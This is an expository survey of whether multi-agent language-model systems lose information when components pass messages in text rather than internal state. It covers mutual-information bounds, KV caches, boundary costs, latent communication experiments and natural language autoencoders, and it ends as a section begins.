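# Natural language as the interface between AI components: information loss and the cost of splitting a system

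## The parts of an AI system and what passes between them

Many AI systems consist of several language models, or several copies of one, that divide a task and send each other messages in ordinary written language. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text and can therefore write text one word at a time. To choose each word, it computes a large set of numbers, most of which never appear in the text, so another model that receives only the text doesn't get them. It is an open question whether a system divided in this way does worse than a single model with the same resources and, if so, whether the cause is the use of text or something else about the division.

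### From text to internal state and back

The standard design for a large language model is the transformer, a neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens match words, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes it through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, an earlier draft of the same book). Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a revised vector of the same length, called the token's hidden state at that layer.

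The revision draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. From each token's vector, the layer computes three others, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the current token and every earlier one by multiplying the current token's query by each one's key, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The weighted sum of the values feeds into the current token's new vector. In the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the last word could refer to either noun, and in the textbook's illustration the attention weights for "it" fall heavily on both "chicken" and "road". The hidden state at that point may hold both readings, before later words show which is right.

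Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values of earlier tokens never change as the text grows. The software that runs a model stores them in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of ways to connect models without text, distinguishes two phases of inference. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores its keys and values in the cache. During decoding, it produces one token at a time and adds an entry to the cache at each step. Hidden states and the KV cache make up most of what researchers mean by a model's internal state.

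To produce output, the model converts the final hidden state of the last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "so long and thanks for", the model in Jurafsky and Martin's example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. The text doesn't include the probabilities, so "all" looks the same whether its probability was 0.44 or 0.99.

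A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can convey at most log₂ 150,000 bits, or about 17.2. *StateBridge* (2026), which proposes a way to pass hidden states between models, calculates that a 64-token message can therefore convey at most about 1,101 bits, and notes that many different hidden states can produce the same text. Liu puts the raw size of one hidden state at more than 40,000 bits. The cache is larger still. In Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model with 34 layers, it holds 136 kilobytes of keys and values for each token, compared with 5 kilobytes for a single hidden vector, according to *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

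These figures exaggerate the gap because they measure storage. A model computes keys and values deterministically from the hidden vectors, and the hidden vectors deterministically from the tokens. Qasim and colleagues had six models generate 30 tokens each in two ways, once with the cache and once by processing the entire text again at every step. Both ways produced identical tokens every time, and the second was 1.7 to 3.8 times slower. (The largest model had 4 billion parameters, but the reasoning depends on the architecture, not on size.) At 136 kilobytes a token, a text of 10,000 tokens would fill about 1.4 gigabytes of cache, while the tokens that determine every number in it take up about 20 kilobytes. A second copy of the model that receives all 10,000 tokens in the same order can rebuild the same state without losing information, though rebuilding it takes extra time.

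When a model continues its own text, the keys and values from earlier positions remain in the cache, and later tokens can attend to them. Liu writes that a model's alternatives, and its uncertainty about them, disappear the moment it samples a token, which seems too strong for this case. The loss happens at the boundary between components, where one component's output becomes another's input and the rest of the first component's state isn't passed on.

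### A planner and a coder

Suppose a company's software fails whenever a customer exports a large report, and the company assigns two agents, a planner and a coder, to fix it. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with its own instructions and context, and often with tools such as a search engine or a command line. The planner processes the complaint, an error log and four source files, about 10,000 tokens in all, and works through a few possible fixes. It then sends the coder a message telling it to write the report in batches of 1,000 rows, keep the function's name and arguments unchanged, and add a test with 50,000 rows.

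The coder gets only those thirty or so words and its own standing instructions, not the log, the files, the planner's reasoning or the planner's cache. Suppose one of the four files belongs to a billing program that collects each report as soon as its file appears. If the coder follows the message, the billing program will collect a report with only its first thousand rows. If the planner wrote the code itself, it would still have the billing program's file in its cache, and attention could draw on it when the model reached the line that creates the report.

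There are two simple remedies, each with a limitation. The planner could have added a sentence about the billing program, but only if it had already identified the risk when it wrote the message. The coder could open the files itself, if it has access to them, but it would have to process thousands of tokens a second time. Much of what the message leaves out does no harm, because the coder doesn't need to know the customer's exact wording or how close the planner came to choosing batches of 2,000.

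In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) study much the same arrangement, in which a reasoning agent writes a plan and an actor carries it out. They argue that the written plan conveys only one line of reasoning and leaves out the others, and that many of its words serve only to make it read well.

### Names for divided systems

Researchers distinguish single-agent from multi-agent systems by counting control loops. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) and *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) define the two in nearly the same way. In a single-agent system, one model does all the planning and acting within one sequential loop, even if it uses tools or criticises its own drafts. A multi-agent system has several agents that exchange messages, share a memory or follow an orchestrated protocol, and each may keep its own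 context, objectives and tools. In Kim and colleagues' classification, agents may work in isolation until a last step combines their answers, exchange messages as peers, communicate through a central orchestrator, or combine central control with contact between peers.

A pipeline is more rigid because its components run in a fixed order, and each one's output is the next one's input. Speech researchers call this a cascade. A common cascade transcribes a recording and passes the transcript to a language model.

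The broadest term is compound AI system, which goes back to Zaharia and colleagues (2024) and covers any system that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a common label for multi-agent systems and pipelines, which researchers often do not distinguish. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) counts agents, tools, orchestrators and retrievers (programs that fetch documents) among the components. The categories overlap, since one model with a search engine is both a compound system and a single-agent system.

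### Three things a designer can split

Lee and colleagues formally describe a component as a function. Its input joins the outputs of the components that feed it, and its behaviour depends on textual settings, such as the prompt, and numerical ones, chiefly the weights a model acquires in training. So a designer can divide the context among components, or the roles that prompts assign, or the weights that hold a capability. These divisions often occur together, but they have different consequences.

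When the context is split, no component has all the information in its context, as with the planner and the coder. Tran and Kiela (2026) use this kind of design for the main multi-agent system in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. A planner breaks a question into ordered steps, workers take the steps in turn and pass messages forward, and an aggregator puts together the answer. Each worker depends on what the previous messages happen to contain, while the single agent used for comparison has the question and all of its own earlier reasoning in one context.

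A system can split roles among agents and still give each agent the full context. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran groups of up to eight agents with identical weights. The model generated a personality, a set of core beliefs and a field of expertise for each agent, and each agent saw the entire conversation before adding to it. Failures in such a group are therefore not caused by missing messages. The agents' internal states can still differ, because a different instruction at the start of a context changes every hidden state after it.

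*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a single agent can play all the roles in a multi-agent system. The proof assumes that every role uses the same weights and sees the same history, that tools give the same result for the same input, that the choice of the next role depends only on the visible history and tool results, and that both versions use the same random draws or none. Each step then draws on the same probability distribution whether one agent takes it or several do, so the transcripts also follow the same distribution. In the paper's implementation, one model keeps a single conversation and receives each new role instruction at the end of it, which lets the software reuse the cache instead of processing the shared history again for every agent. The proof does not cover agents with different histories, which are the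 more relevant case for studying information loss.

Weights are harder to merge than contexts. Xu and colleagues call a workflow heterogeneous if it uses more than one base model. In such a workflow, rearranging contexts will not give one model what another's weights hold. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) concerns an extreme case, in which a language model works with an agent whose representations are not linguistic and some of whose signals are hard to put into text. Replacing the two with a single model would require training one that can do both jobs.

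Xu and colleagues observe that most current multi-agent systems use the same base model in every role, and the agents differ only in prompts, tools and position. Many experiments, including those of Li and colleagues, use this design, so they split contexts or roles but not capabilities. If one agent beats five copies of itself, that is some evidence about the value of dividing up a context, but very little about the value of combining a speech recogniser and a language model, which each do something the other cannot.

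### The argument against splitting

Codification means putting what a person or a model knows into a form that others can read. One idea from the economics of firms is that knowledge moves more easily within an organisation than across its boundary, where more of it has to be codified. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about agents. A single agent keeps one stream of memory that every step of its reasoning can use, whereas a team has to compress the shared context into messages and so incurs what they call a "coordination tax".

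Applied to AI systems, the argument has four steps:

1. Text carries less than the internal state of the model that wrote it.
2. Some of what the text leaves out matters to the task.
3. A single system would have kept that information and used it.
4. The divided system therefore does worse at equal compute.

*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) argues that turning an internal state into language inevitably loses part of it. This is hard to dispute for a short message, but less clear for a full transcript sent to a copy of the same model, which can rebuild the original state from it. The loss can also be harmless. A hidden state contains a great deal that no coder needs, and in the example above, one sentence about the billing program would have been enough. Whether the omitted part affects the answer depends on the task and on how well the sender can predict what the receiver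 will need.

Having information in its context doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Tran and Kiela's theoretical case for the single agent assumes that the agent uses its context perfectly. They acknowledge that real models do not, particularly when the input is long or full of distractions, and that a well-designed team may then match or even outperform the single agent. If a planner picks the few relevant lines out of 10,000 tokens, the coder could do better with those lines than with the full text.

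The conclusion also depends on what "equal compute" means. Tran and Kiela equalise thinking tokens, the tokens a model generates as intermediate reasoning, and do not count prompts or final answers. This count can miss some of the work that a boundary between components creates because, as Liu notes, the receiver has to process a message that the sender has already used compute to generate. When the total is fixed, each agent in a team also gets only a share of it. Kim and colleagues think teams struggle on tasks that involve many tools because each agent runs short of tokens. Agents could run short even if their messages omitted nothing.

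Boundary cost is the performance a system loses because boundaries divide its work, compared with an undivided system that has the same compute and information. If a single agent outperforms a team but has more compute, or documents the team lacked, the result does not demonstrate a boundary cost. Even a loss under equal conditions does not prove that text caused it, because the team can also lose when each agent has too little compute or the agents coordinate poorly.

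## When a message loses information that matters to the answer

Tran and Kiela base their case for the single agent on a theorem about messages of any kind, whether or not they are in words. The theorem uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Uncertainty here means entropy, which is usually counted in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, a choice among four equally likely answers has two, and a fact that everyone knows has none. If Y is the correct answer to a question and C is some evidence, H(Y) is the entropy of the answer before anyone sees the evidence, and H(Y|C) is the average entropy that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference:

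I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C)

A document that always narrows four equally likely answers to two gives one bit of information about the answer, however long the document is.

### One context against a message

In Tran and Kiela's argument, C is everything in the single agent's context, including its earlier reasoning, and M is the message that an agent in a team would write from it. The sender has only C to work from, so M = g(C), where g may include random choices. For anyone who already has C, the message adds nothing about Y. Under that condition the data processing inequality holds:

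I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

Summarising, rewording or calculating can keep information about the answer or lose it, but can't add any.

More information doesn't by itself guarantee fewer mistakes, so Tran and Kiela also prove a result about errors. They define Pₑ(X) as the lowest error rate that any predictor could reach if it saw only X, and they show by simulation that Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M):

1. Take any rule for guessing Y from the message.
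2. Build a new predictor that sees C. It first writes a message from C exactly as the sender would, with the same probabilities.
3. It then applies the original rule to that message and ignores the rest of C.
4. Its guesses match the correct answer exactly as often as the original rule's guesses did.
5. Every error rate that is possible with M is therefore possible with C. Some other rule that uses C directly may do better still.

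In the example of the planner and the coder, a single agent with the error log and all four files could write the planner's thirty-word message, base its code on that message alone, and succeed as often as the coder does. It could also look at the files again, so its best possible result can't be worse than the coder's.

This derivation places no limit on how much a predictor can compute. It applies to comparisons at equal compute only because the simulation takes the single agent about as much compute as the team uses. It also assumes that an agent can act on one message while ignoring everything else in its context.

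### Bits dropped and bits that matter

The inequality allows the two sides to be equal, and it doesn't give the size of the loss when they differ. Suppose C consists of two independent fair bits, a and b, and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The two bits together determine Y, so I(Y;C) is one bit.

| Message | Bits of C it drops | Bits about Y it keeps | Lowest error rate |
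|---|---|---|---|
| Both a and b | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| a | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| a xor b | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| The probability that Y = 1, judged from a alone | 2 | 0 | 50% |

The messages "a" and "a xor b" are equally long and drop the same amount of information from C, but "a xor b" is the answer. A receiver that gets "a" can only guess the answer, because b is equally likely to equal a or differ from it. A receiver that already knows b can compute the answer from "a", so either message works equally well.

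The loss that matters is I(Y;C|M), the information about the answer Y that C would still give to someone who already had the message M. It equals I(Y;C) − I(Y;M), and text is task-sufficient when this loss is zero. The loss can't be calculated from the sizes of a hidden state (tens of thousands of bits) and a token (about 17 bits), because nearly all of those bits may have nothing to do with Y.

Losing information about the answer can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose C shows whether the chance that Y = 1 is 90% or 60%, and the two cases are equally common. C then provides about 0.09 bits of information about Y. But the best guess is 1 in both cases, so a predictor without C would make the same guesses and be wrong just as often, a quarter of the time. The only loss is that its output could no longer distinguish cases with a 10% chance of error from cases with a 40% chance.

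Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested a version of the exclusive-or problem on language models. One agent knows which connector a customer ordered, and another knows which connector the company delivered. If there are two equally likely types, each agent can correctly report a 50% chance of a match whatever it has seen, so the two reports together give no information about whether the connectors match. The test also covered capacity and temperature limits, which made some of the reports informative. With the best method of combining the agents' probabilities, each of the three models got 44 of 60 cases right. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications to a final reader, each got all 60. The two Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so their errors came from sending probabilities instead of specifications.

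In another task with nine settings, Chu and Shen calculated the loss in advance as a conditional mutual information, then measured the extra prediction error. For the larger Qwen model, the two values differed by at most 0.020 nats, or about 0.03 bits. An exact calculation was possible because the tasks are artificial. For documents and program code, nobody knows the joint probabilities that the formula requires.

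Another of Chu and Shen's tasks measures the effect of not knowing what the receiver will need. One agent holds a table of yes-or-no entries, and another knows which entry the question concerns. For a table of 64 entries, a sender that doesn't know the question needs on the order of 64 bits to be reliable. If the other agent asks first, six bits identify the entry and one bit answers. With messages limited to 64 tokens, asking first gave 100 correct answers out of 100 for both Qwen models, while sending as many entries as would fit gave 74. The difference disappeared, without any conversation, when the sender replaced its wordy format with hexadecimal, which is compact enough to fit the whole table into 64 tokens.

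### What the receiver already has

Tran and Kiela's proof compares a predictor given C with one given only M. Agents in real pipelines usually receive more than the message. In Tran and Kiela's sequential system, each worker's prompt contains the original question, the full plan and the outputs of the earlier steps, and the final aggregator also gets the question. The relevant loss is then I(Y;C|Q,M), where Q is the question. It can't exceed I(Y;C|M), because Q is part of C, and it may be far smaller.

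In these experiments the loss is zero. The questions ask for facts about the world, and the prompts include no documents, so the single agent's reasoning depends only on the question, the model's weights and random draws. Every worker has the same question and weights, and the random draws contain no information about the answer. Therefore I(Y;C) = I(Y;Q) = I(Y;Q,M), and the theorem implies only that ideal predictors would tie. When the single agent did better in Tran and Kiela's tests, the cause can't have been evidence missing from the messages.

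*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves the general result that if the agents' private evidence adds nothing about the answer to what they all share, no exchange of messages adds anything either, however many rounds it lasts. The best accuracy from the shared context and the whole conversation then equals the best accuracy from the shared context alone. Communication can add information only if some agent has evidence that others lack, and that evidence can be useless until it is complete. For example, when Y is the exclusive-or of three bits, each held by a different agent, any two agents can pool their bits and still know nothing about Y.

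Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the result doesn't rank debate against independent sampling for actual models, which benefit from extra computation on a context they already have. The same caution applies to the single agent. A worker that receives the question and a terse result from the previous step lacks the reasoning behind that result, and can reconstruct it only by using more tokens. The handoff therefore discards work that was already done. Mutual information doesn't measure this loss, because it counts anything that could be calculated as already known.

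The planner and the coder are a different case. If the coder can't open the billing program's file, it can't work out what the file contains, however long it thinks.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that does count finished work. Their example is an intercepted message encrypted with RSA, a standard method whose encryption key is public. Anyone with unlimited computation could recover the plain text, so the encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with, say, the enemy's plans, even though the encrypted text is useless to an interceptor with realistic computing power.

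They replace the ideal predictor with a predictive family V, a set of models that the reader is able to run. The usable entropy H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average of −log f[x](y) over all models f in V, where f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the true answer after seeing x. With no evidence at all, written ∅, the same calculation gives H_V(Y|∅). Usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

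If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. If V contains only models that read plain language, usable information is close to zero for the encrypted text and larger for the decrypted text, so decryption increases it. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to datasets, says that nothing is violated because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The two descriptions are compatible because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and does not hold for usable information.

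By this measure, a message can be more useful to a receiver than the context it came from. Suppose a long file contains a thousand scattered bits and the question is whether the number of ones is even. A model that has to answer at once would probably do little better than guess, unless another model has already counted the ones and sent it the answer in one word. For the same reason, the size of an internal state is limited evidence of how useful it is. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that encodes an answer in a highly nonlinear form may have high mutual information with the answer and still be of little use to a given predictor.

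None of this is a reason to prefer a team over a single agent with the same total compute. The single agent can also do the count, write down the result and keep the file. Xu and colleagues require that every reader in V can ignore all of its evidence. If we make the somewhat stronger assumption that a reader can ignore any part of its input, having both the file and the result is never worse than having the result alone. A separate sender then helps only if it has weights or tools that the single agent lacks, or if the single agent can't in practice ignore the file.

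A message can also fail even when it contains everything relevant. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, prove that for some tasks, a limited receiver makes no errors when given the raw context but errs nearly half the time when given a shorter message with all the needed information. Their construction is deliberately extreme, but Chu and Shen observed a mild form of the effect. When they enlarged the table to 1,024 entries and sent all of it in hexadecimal, the larger Qwen model answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. With eight times the allowance for reasoning, it answered all 25 correctly.

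Xie and colleagues divide the loss after a handoff into three parts: what the sender leaves out, what the receiver doesn't take in, and what the receiver takes in but doesn't act on correctly. Better wording can reduce the last two even when it adds no information. Final accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these three losses, so low accuracy in a team is weak evidence that its messages omitted something.

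### When the full context gets in the way

To account for models that use long or cluttered inputs poorly, Tran and Kiela replace C with a degraded version, C̃_α = T_α(C). T_α may delete, mask or replace parts of the context or add distractions. The severity is α, and α = 0 leaves the context intact. They assume that a more degraded version can always be made from a less degraded one, so the data processing inequality applies again and the lowest possible error rate cannot fall as α increases.

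However, the message comes from C, not from C̃_α. The theorem still gives I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), but it doesn't determine whether I(Y;C̃_α) is larger or smaller than I(Y;M). A team may therefore outperform the single agent at some level of degradation.

The model's assumptions favor the team, because an agent has to read C to write the message, and a sender that is the same language model with the same long input should show the same degradation. The team gains only if the sender's job is easier than the whole task, as finding a relevant paragraph may be, or if each agent reads a smaller part of C.

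Tran and Kiela's test found a reversal. With 30% of tokens replaced at random, the single agent scored 24.3% and the sequential team 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the team scored 22.5% and the single agent 20.0%. Masking produced a smaller reversal, and deletion and added distractors produced none at the highest levels tested. But the corruption affected the reasoning that the model had just generated, not the question or any source document. The result therefore shows that splitting a task into steps can protect against damage to that reasoning, but not that it helps with long inputs.

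Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, replace the arbitrary severity α with something that grows as an agent works, the length of its context. Their task is a chain of L steps, each of which adds k tokens. They measure the cost of a step as the negative logarithm of its chance of success, so that costs add up along the chain. In the simplest version, the cost rises by λ for every token in the context. A single agent carries the full history to the end. In the divided system, a new agent takes over after every step with only a summary of s tokens, and each handoff adds a fixed cost h for whatever the summary omits. The divided system does better when

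L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

In their example, an agent reconciles a ledger with 400 tokens per transaction, 300-token summaries, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of steps, while a single agent's failure rate reaches 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. The formula gives a threshold of 21.5 transactions, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions and a chain of agents should handle longer ones. If λ is zero, the single agent never does worse than the chain, whatever the ledger's length, as Tran and Kiela conclude for an agent that uses its context perfectly.

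Those numbers are invented, but Anchan and Sen also ran the task with a real model and agents that took five steps each. From separate measurements of how much accuracy fell as context grew and how much a handoff reduced it, they predicted that the divided system would win beyond a depth of 10. It won at depths of 20, 50 and 100, and its success rate was always within 9 percentage points of the prediction. These results support the predicted winner on long ledgers, but they don't show whether the lead changes at 10, because no depth below 20 was tested. The experiment also covers only one task and one model.

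A single agent can get this gain by periodically clearing its context and continuing from its own summary. Anchan and Sen count such an agent as a divided system in their model. It loses information in the same way at each reset, because it discards the rest of its state.

Xie and colleagues compare a message with the context behind it more directly. On ContextBench, a test of finding the right code to work on, a small Qwen model chose both the right target and the right type of action in 63.3% of steps when it saw only its own limited view. Adding the sender's full context reduced this to 29.4%, while adding a short message from the sender, a much larger model, instead raised it to 77.5%. When a copy of the small model wrote the messages, accuracy was 56.5%, far better than with the full context but worse than with no message. On ToolSandbox, a test of using software tools, the order was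 nearly the opposite, with 90.3% for the full context, 88.9% for neither and 65.3% for the larger model's messages. The full context can help or hurt the same receiver, and the theorem can't predict which because it assumes that extra context never hurts.

### New observations

The premise that M is a function of C also fails if a worker opens a file that the single agent never saw, because the worker's message can then contain information about Y that isn't in C.

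*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) splits a planner's chance of failure into V(H) + e(H), where H is the information the planner has. V(H) is the lowest failure rate possible with H, and e(H) is the excess caused by using H badly. Reflection, such as a critic checking a plan against the same reports, can reduce only e(H). An agent that retrieves another record can also reduce V(H).

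Retrieval gives a team an advantage over a single agent only if the single agent couldn't have retrieved the same information. According to Anchan and Sen's summary, an earlier version of the paper proved that without new outside signals, no network of delegates can beat an ideal central decision maker with the same information. If the workers have search tools and the single agent doesn't, a win for the workers shows the benefit of search rather than of splitting the system.

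When the recipient can consult the sources, a good message also has to guide what it reads next. Ao and colleagues analyse two providers who must offer the same appointment slot. Suppose there are 100 slots, numbered 00 to 99, and each provider has one and may report one digit of its slot number. If both report the first digit and the digits agree, ten shared slots remain possible, and the coordinator may need ten checks of the records to be certain. If one reports the first digit and the other reports the second, only one shared slot is possible and two checks are enough. All the reports are equally short, accurate and informative about their own provider. Which digit is more useful to report depends on which one the other provider reports, and neither provider can work that out from its own record.

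### Rebuilding the sender's state from a transcript

So far, the context C has meant evidence and reasoning in general. When the sender is a language model, C could also mean its entire internal state, which a second copy of the same model can rebuild if it gets every token in order.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, state the equivalence as a theorem about LatentMAS, their method for passing caches between agents. An agent that receives its predecessor's cache produces the same output as one that receives the predecessor's inputs and outputs and processes them itself. The proof goes layer by layer. The same model given the same inputs computes the same keys and values in the first layer. Attention over them gives the same result, so the second layer starts from the same vectors, and the same reasoning applies through the last layer.

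Zou and colleagues offer the theorem as evidence that passing a cache is lossless. It is equally good evidence that passing a full transcript is lossless, apart from rounding differences between machines, if the sender reasoned in ordinary tokens. From the transcript, the receiver can recover the probability the sender gave to each word it wrote and each word it did not choose.

The proof depends on the same model having the same inputs, and most pipelines don't meet that condition:

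- **The prompt.** The sender's cache covers its instructions and documents as well as what it wrote. In the text pipelines that Zou and colleagues use for comparison, the next agent gets the question and the previous agent's reasoning, but not that agent's instructions. The receiver's hidden states will differ from the sender's. If the missing instructions only assigned a role, no evidence about the answer is lost, but if they included the four source files, a great deal may be.
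- **Positions.** When the receiver's own instructions come before the transcript, every token in it moves to a later position, and many models build position into the stored keys. In models that use only the distances between tokens, the shift alone does little. The larger change is that each token can now attend to the new instructions.
- **The weights.** A different model reads the same tokens and computes different vectors, possibly of a different length. It gets all the evidence in the text but can't reconstruct what the sender made of it. If the sender relied on a fact from its training that the receiver never learned, it has to write that fact down. A message of this kind can also give the receiver information that the original context lacked.

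A summary fails in a more basic way because many different contexts can lead to the same thirty words. Even an identical copy of the planner couldn't work back from the message to the billing program. The loss is then I(Y;C|Q,M), which can range from nothing to the whole answer. A longer message isn't necessarily safer, since it could list everything except the relevant file.

The transcript is also incomplete if the sender did some of its reasoning without producing text. In LatentMAS, an agent feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, after a small adjustment, and never samples a token for that step. The equivalence theorem still applies, but the outputs that the receiver needs are now vectors, which the transcript doesn't record. These steps involve no random draws, so a copy of the model with the same prompt could repeat them and get the same vectors. By the data processing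 inequality, the vectors contain no information about the answer that the prompt lacked, so a copy that has the prompt but not the vectors only has to recompute them. A different model couldn't repeat the steps, so it would need the vectors in a form it could read, or a description of them in words.

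## How much of a model's internal state survives in text

### Capacity

Zou and colleagues also calculate how long a text would have to be to replace an agent's latent steps. Suppose the agent takes m steps, each step produces a hidden state of d numbers, and the vocabulary has |V| tokens. By their theorem, a text that expresses the steps without loss needs at least on the order of d·m / log |V| tokens. The proof counts possibilities:

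1. It assumes that concepts are linear directions. Each hidden state is a sum of d independent directions, one for each concept, and each direction has a coefficient of 1, −1 or 0, depending on whether the concept is present in a positive sense, present in a negative sense or absent.
2. One hidden state then has 3^d possible values, and a sequence of m hidden states has 3^(d·m).
3. A text of n tokens has |V|^n possible values.
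4. Every sequence of hidden states needs a text of its own, so |V|^n must be at least 3^(d·m). It follows that n is at least d·m / log₃ |V|.

Zou and colleagues conclude that latent steps can be 235.7, 377.1 and 471.4 times as efficient as text for the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. These ratios use the base-3 logarithm from the last step of the proof. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a hidden state has 2,560 numbers and the vocabulary has 151,936 tokens. The base-3 logarithm of 151,936 is about 10.86, and 2,560 divided by 10.86 is 235.7.

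The 3 reflects the three permitted coefficients, which are an assumption and not a measurement. Other assumptions give very different results for the same model:

| Assumption about one hidden state | Bits | Tokens with the same capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2,560 numbers takes up 16 bits | 40,960 | 2,380 |
| Each of 2,560 concepts is positive, negative or absent | 4,058 | 236 |
| The same, but exactly 50 of the concepts are present | 401 | 23 |

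All three rows count the hidden states that could exist, not those that occur in practice. In LatentMAS, the prompt determines the latent steps, so prompts of 200 tokens can produce at most |V|^200 different sequences of steps. By the theorem's count, however, 40 steps of the 8-billion-parameter model would need about 15,000 tokens of text.

A channel can also have far more capacity than its messages use. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) converted the vectors that trained agents send each other into a much more compact code. In a single run, the agents' average accuracy changed little when they received vectors reconstructed from this code instead of the originals.

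### Features lost on a round trip

A better measure of loss would compare what a hidden state represents before and after a model puts it into words. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders for this. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into an internal code. In a sparse autoencoder, the code is a long list of numbers, and a penalty during training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one input. Each number corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, called a feature, and the network rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the few active features.

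Features often match something recognisable, such as a concept, a named entity or a pattern of syntax. However, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards only accurate reconstruction from a few features. People or models name each feature afterwards by looking for what the inputs that activate it have in common. A count of lost features therefore includes features for wording as well as meaning.

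In *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, Wenzel (2026) set out to show that models represent complex concepts they can't fully express in text. The study compared three channels between agents: dense hidden states, the sparse codes that an autoencoder makes from them, and text. To measure how much each channel revealed about the concept under discussion, Wenzel used a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell concepts apart. The probe was right 99.4% of the time with the sparse codes, which were 28 times smaller than the dense hidden states, and 80.4% of the time with text.

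Wenzel then converted hidden states to text and back, and checked which features were still active. Of the features that were originally active, 88% no longer were. A different set had replaced them, so the original features had not simply become weaker.

The channels also had to work between models of different families. Wenzel used Procrustes alignment, which fits one set of points onto another, to match the hidden states of Llama and Mistral. For 92% of vectors from one model, the closest match in the other model after alignment was the correct one. The alignment lowered performance by 3 to 10 percentage points, and nonlinear methods reduced this loss.

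The last test used the channels for tasks that required agents to convey concepts across languages. The latent channel matched text but never outperformed it, and adding latent features to a text message did not help. Wenzel therefore rejected the original hypothesis and concluded that the lost features mostly or entirely encode surface form rather than meaning needed for the tasks.

The two sets of results are compatible. The gap between 99.4% and 80.4% shows that concepts are easier for a probe to pick out from sparse codes. It does not show that the text omits them, because a probe is a simple classifier and a language model can infer from a sentence what a probe misses. The 88% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many features paraphrasing alone would change, since it should change the features for wording even when the meaning stays the same.

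But a tie on these tasks is weak evidence about harder ones. If the receiver only needs to know which concept the sender has in mind, a word or two may be enough, and then no other channel could do better. Wenzel calls for deeper tasks that involve more complex concepts.

### Putting a hidden state into words

An agent's message usually describes its task rather than its internal state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train models to put that state into words. It uses two adapted copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives one hidden state, inserted where the vector for a word would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the hidden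 state. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions and teaches the reconstructor to reduce its error.

Their measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean hidden state)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Both copies first learned from summaries of the text before each hidden state, which typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models, and from 0.38 to 0.71 for Google's Gemma-3-27B. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a replication outside Anthropic, on a Qwen model, that reached 0.70 with about a fifth of the data Anthropic used to reach 0.75.

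A description of several hundred tokens misses 20% to 40% of the variance in a single vector, from one layer at one token. At 500 tokens a vector, describing one layer of the planner's state over its 10,000 tokens of input would take 5 million tokens. Sending the input itself would take 10,000 tokens and lose nothing if the receiver is a copy of the same model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could make good reconstruction possible by copying its context verbatim. Their verbalizers sometimes quote a sentence, but they can't copy everything because the training contexts are longer than the descriptions.

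#### What the descriptions preserve

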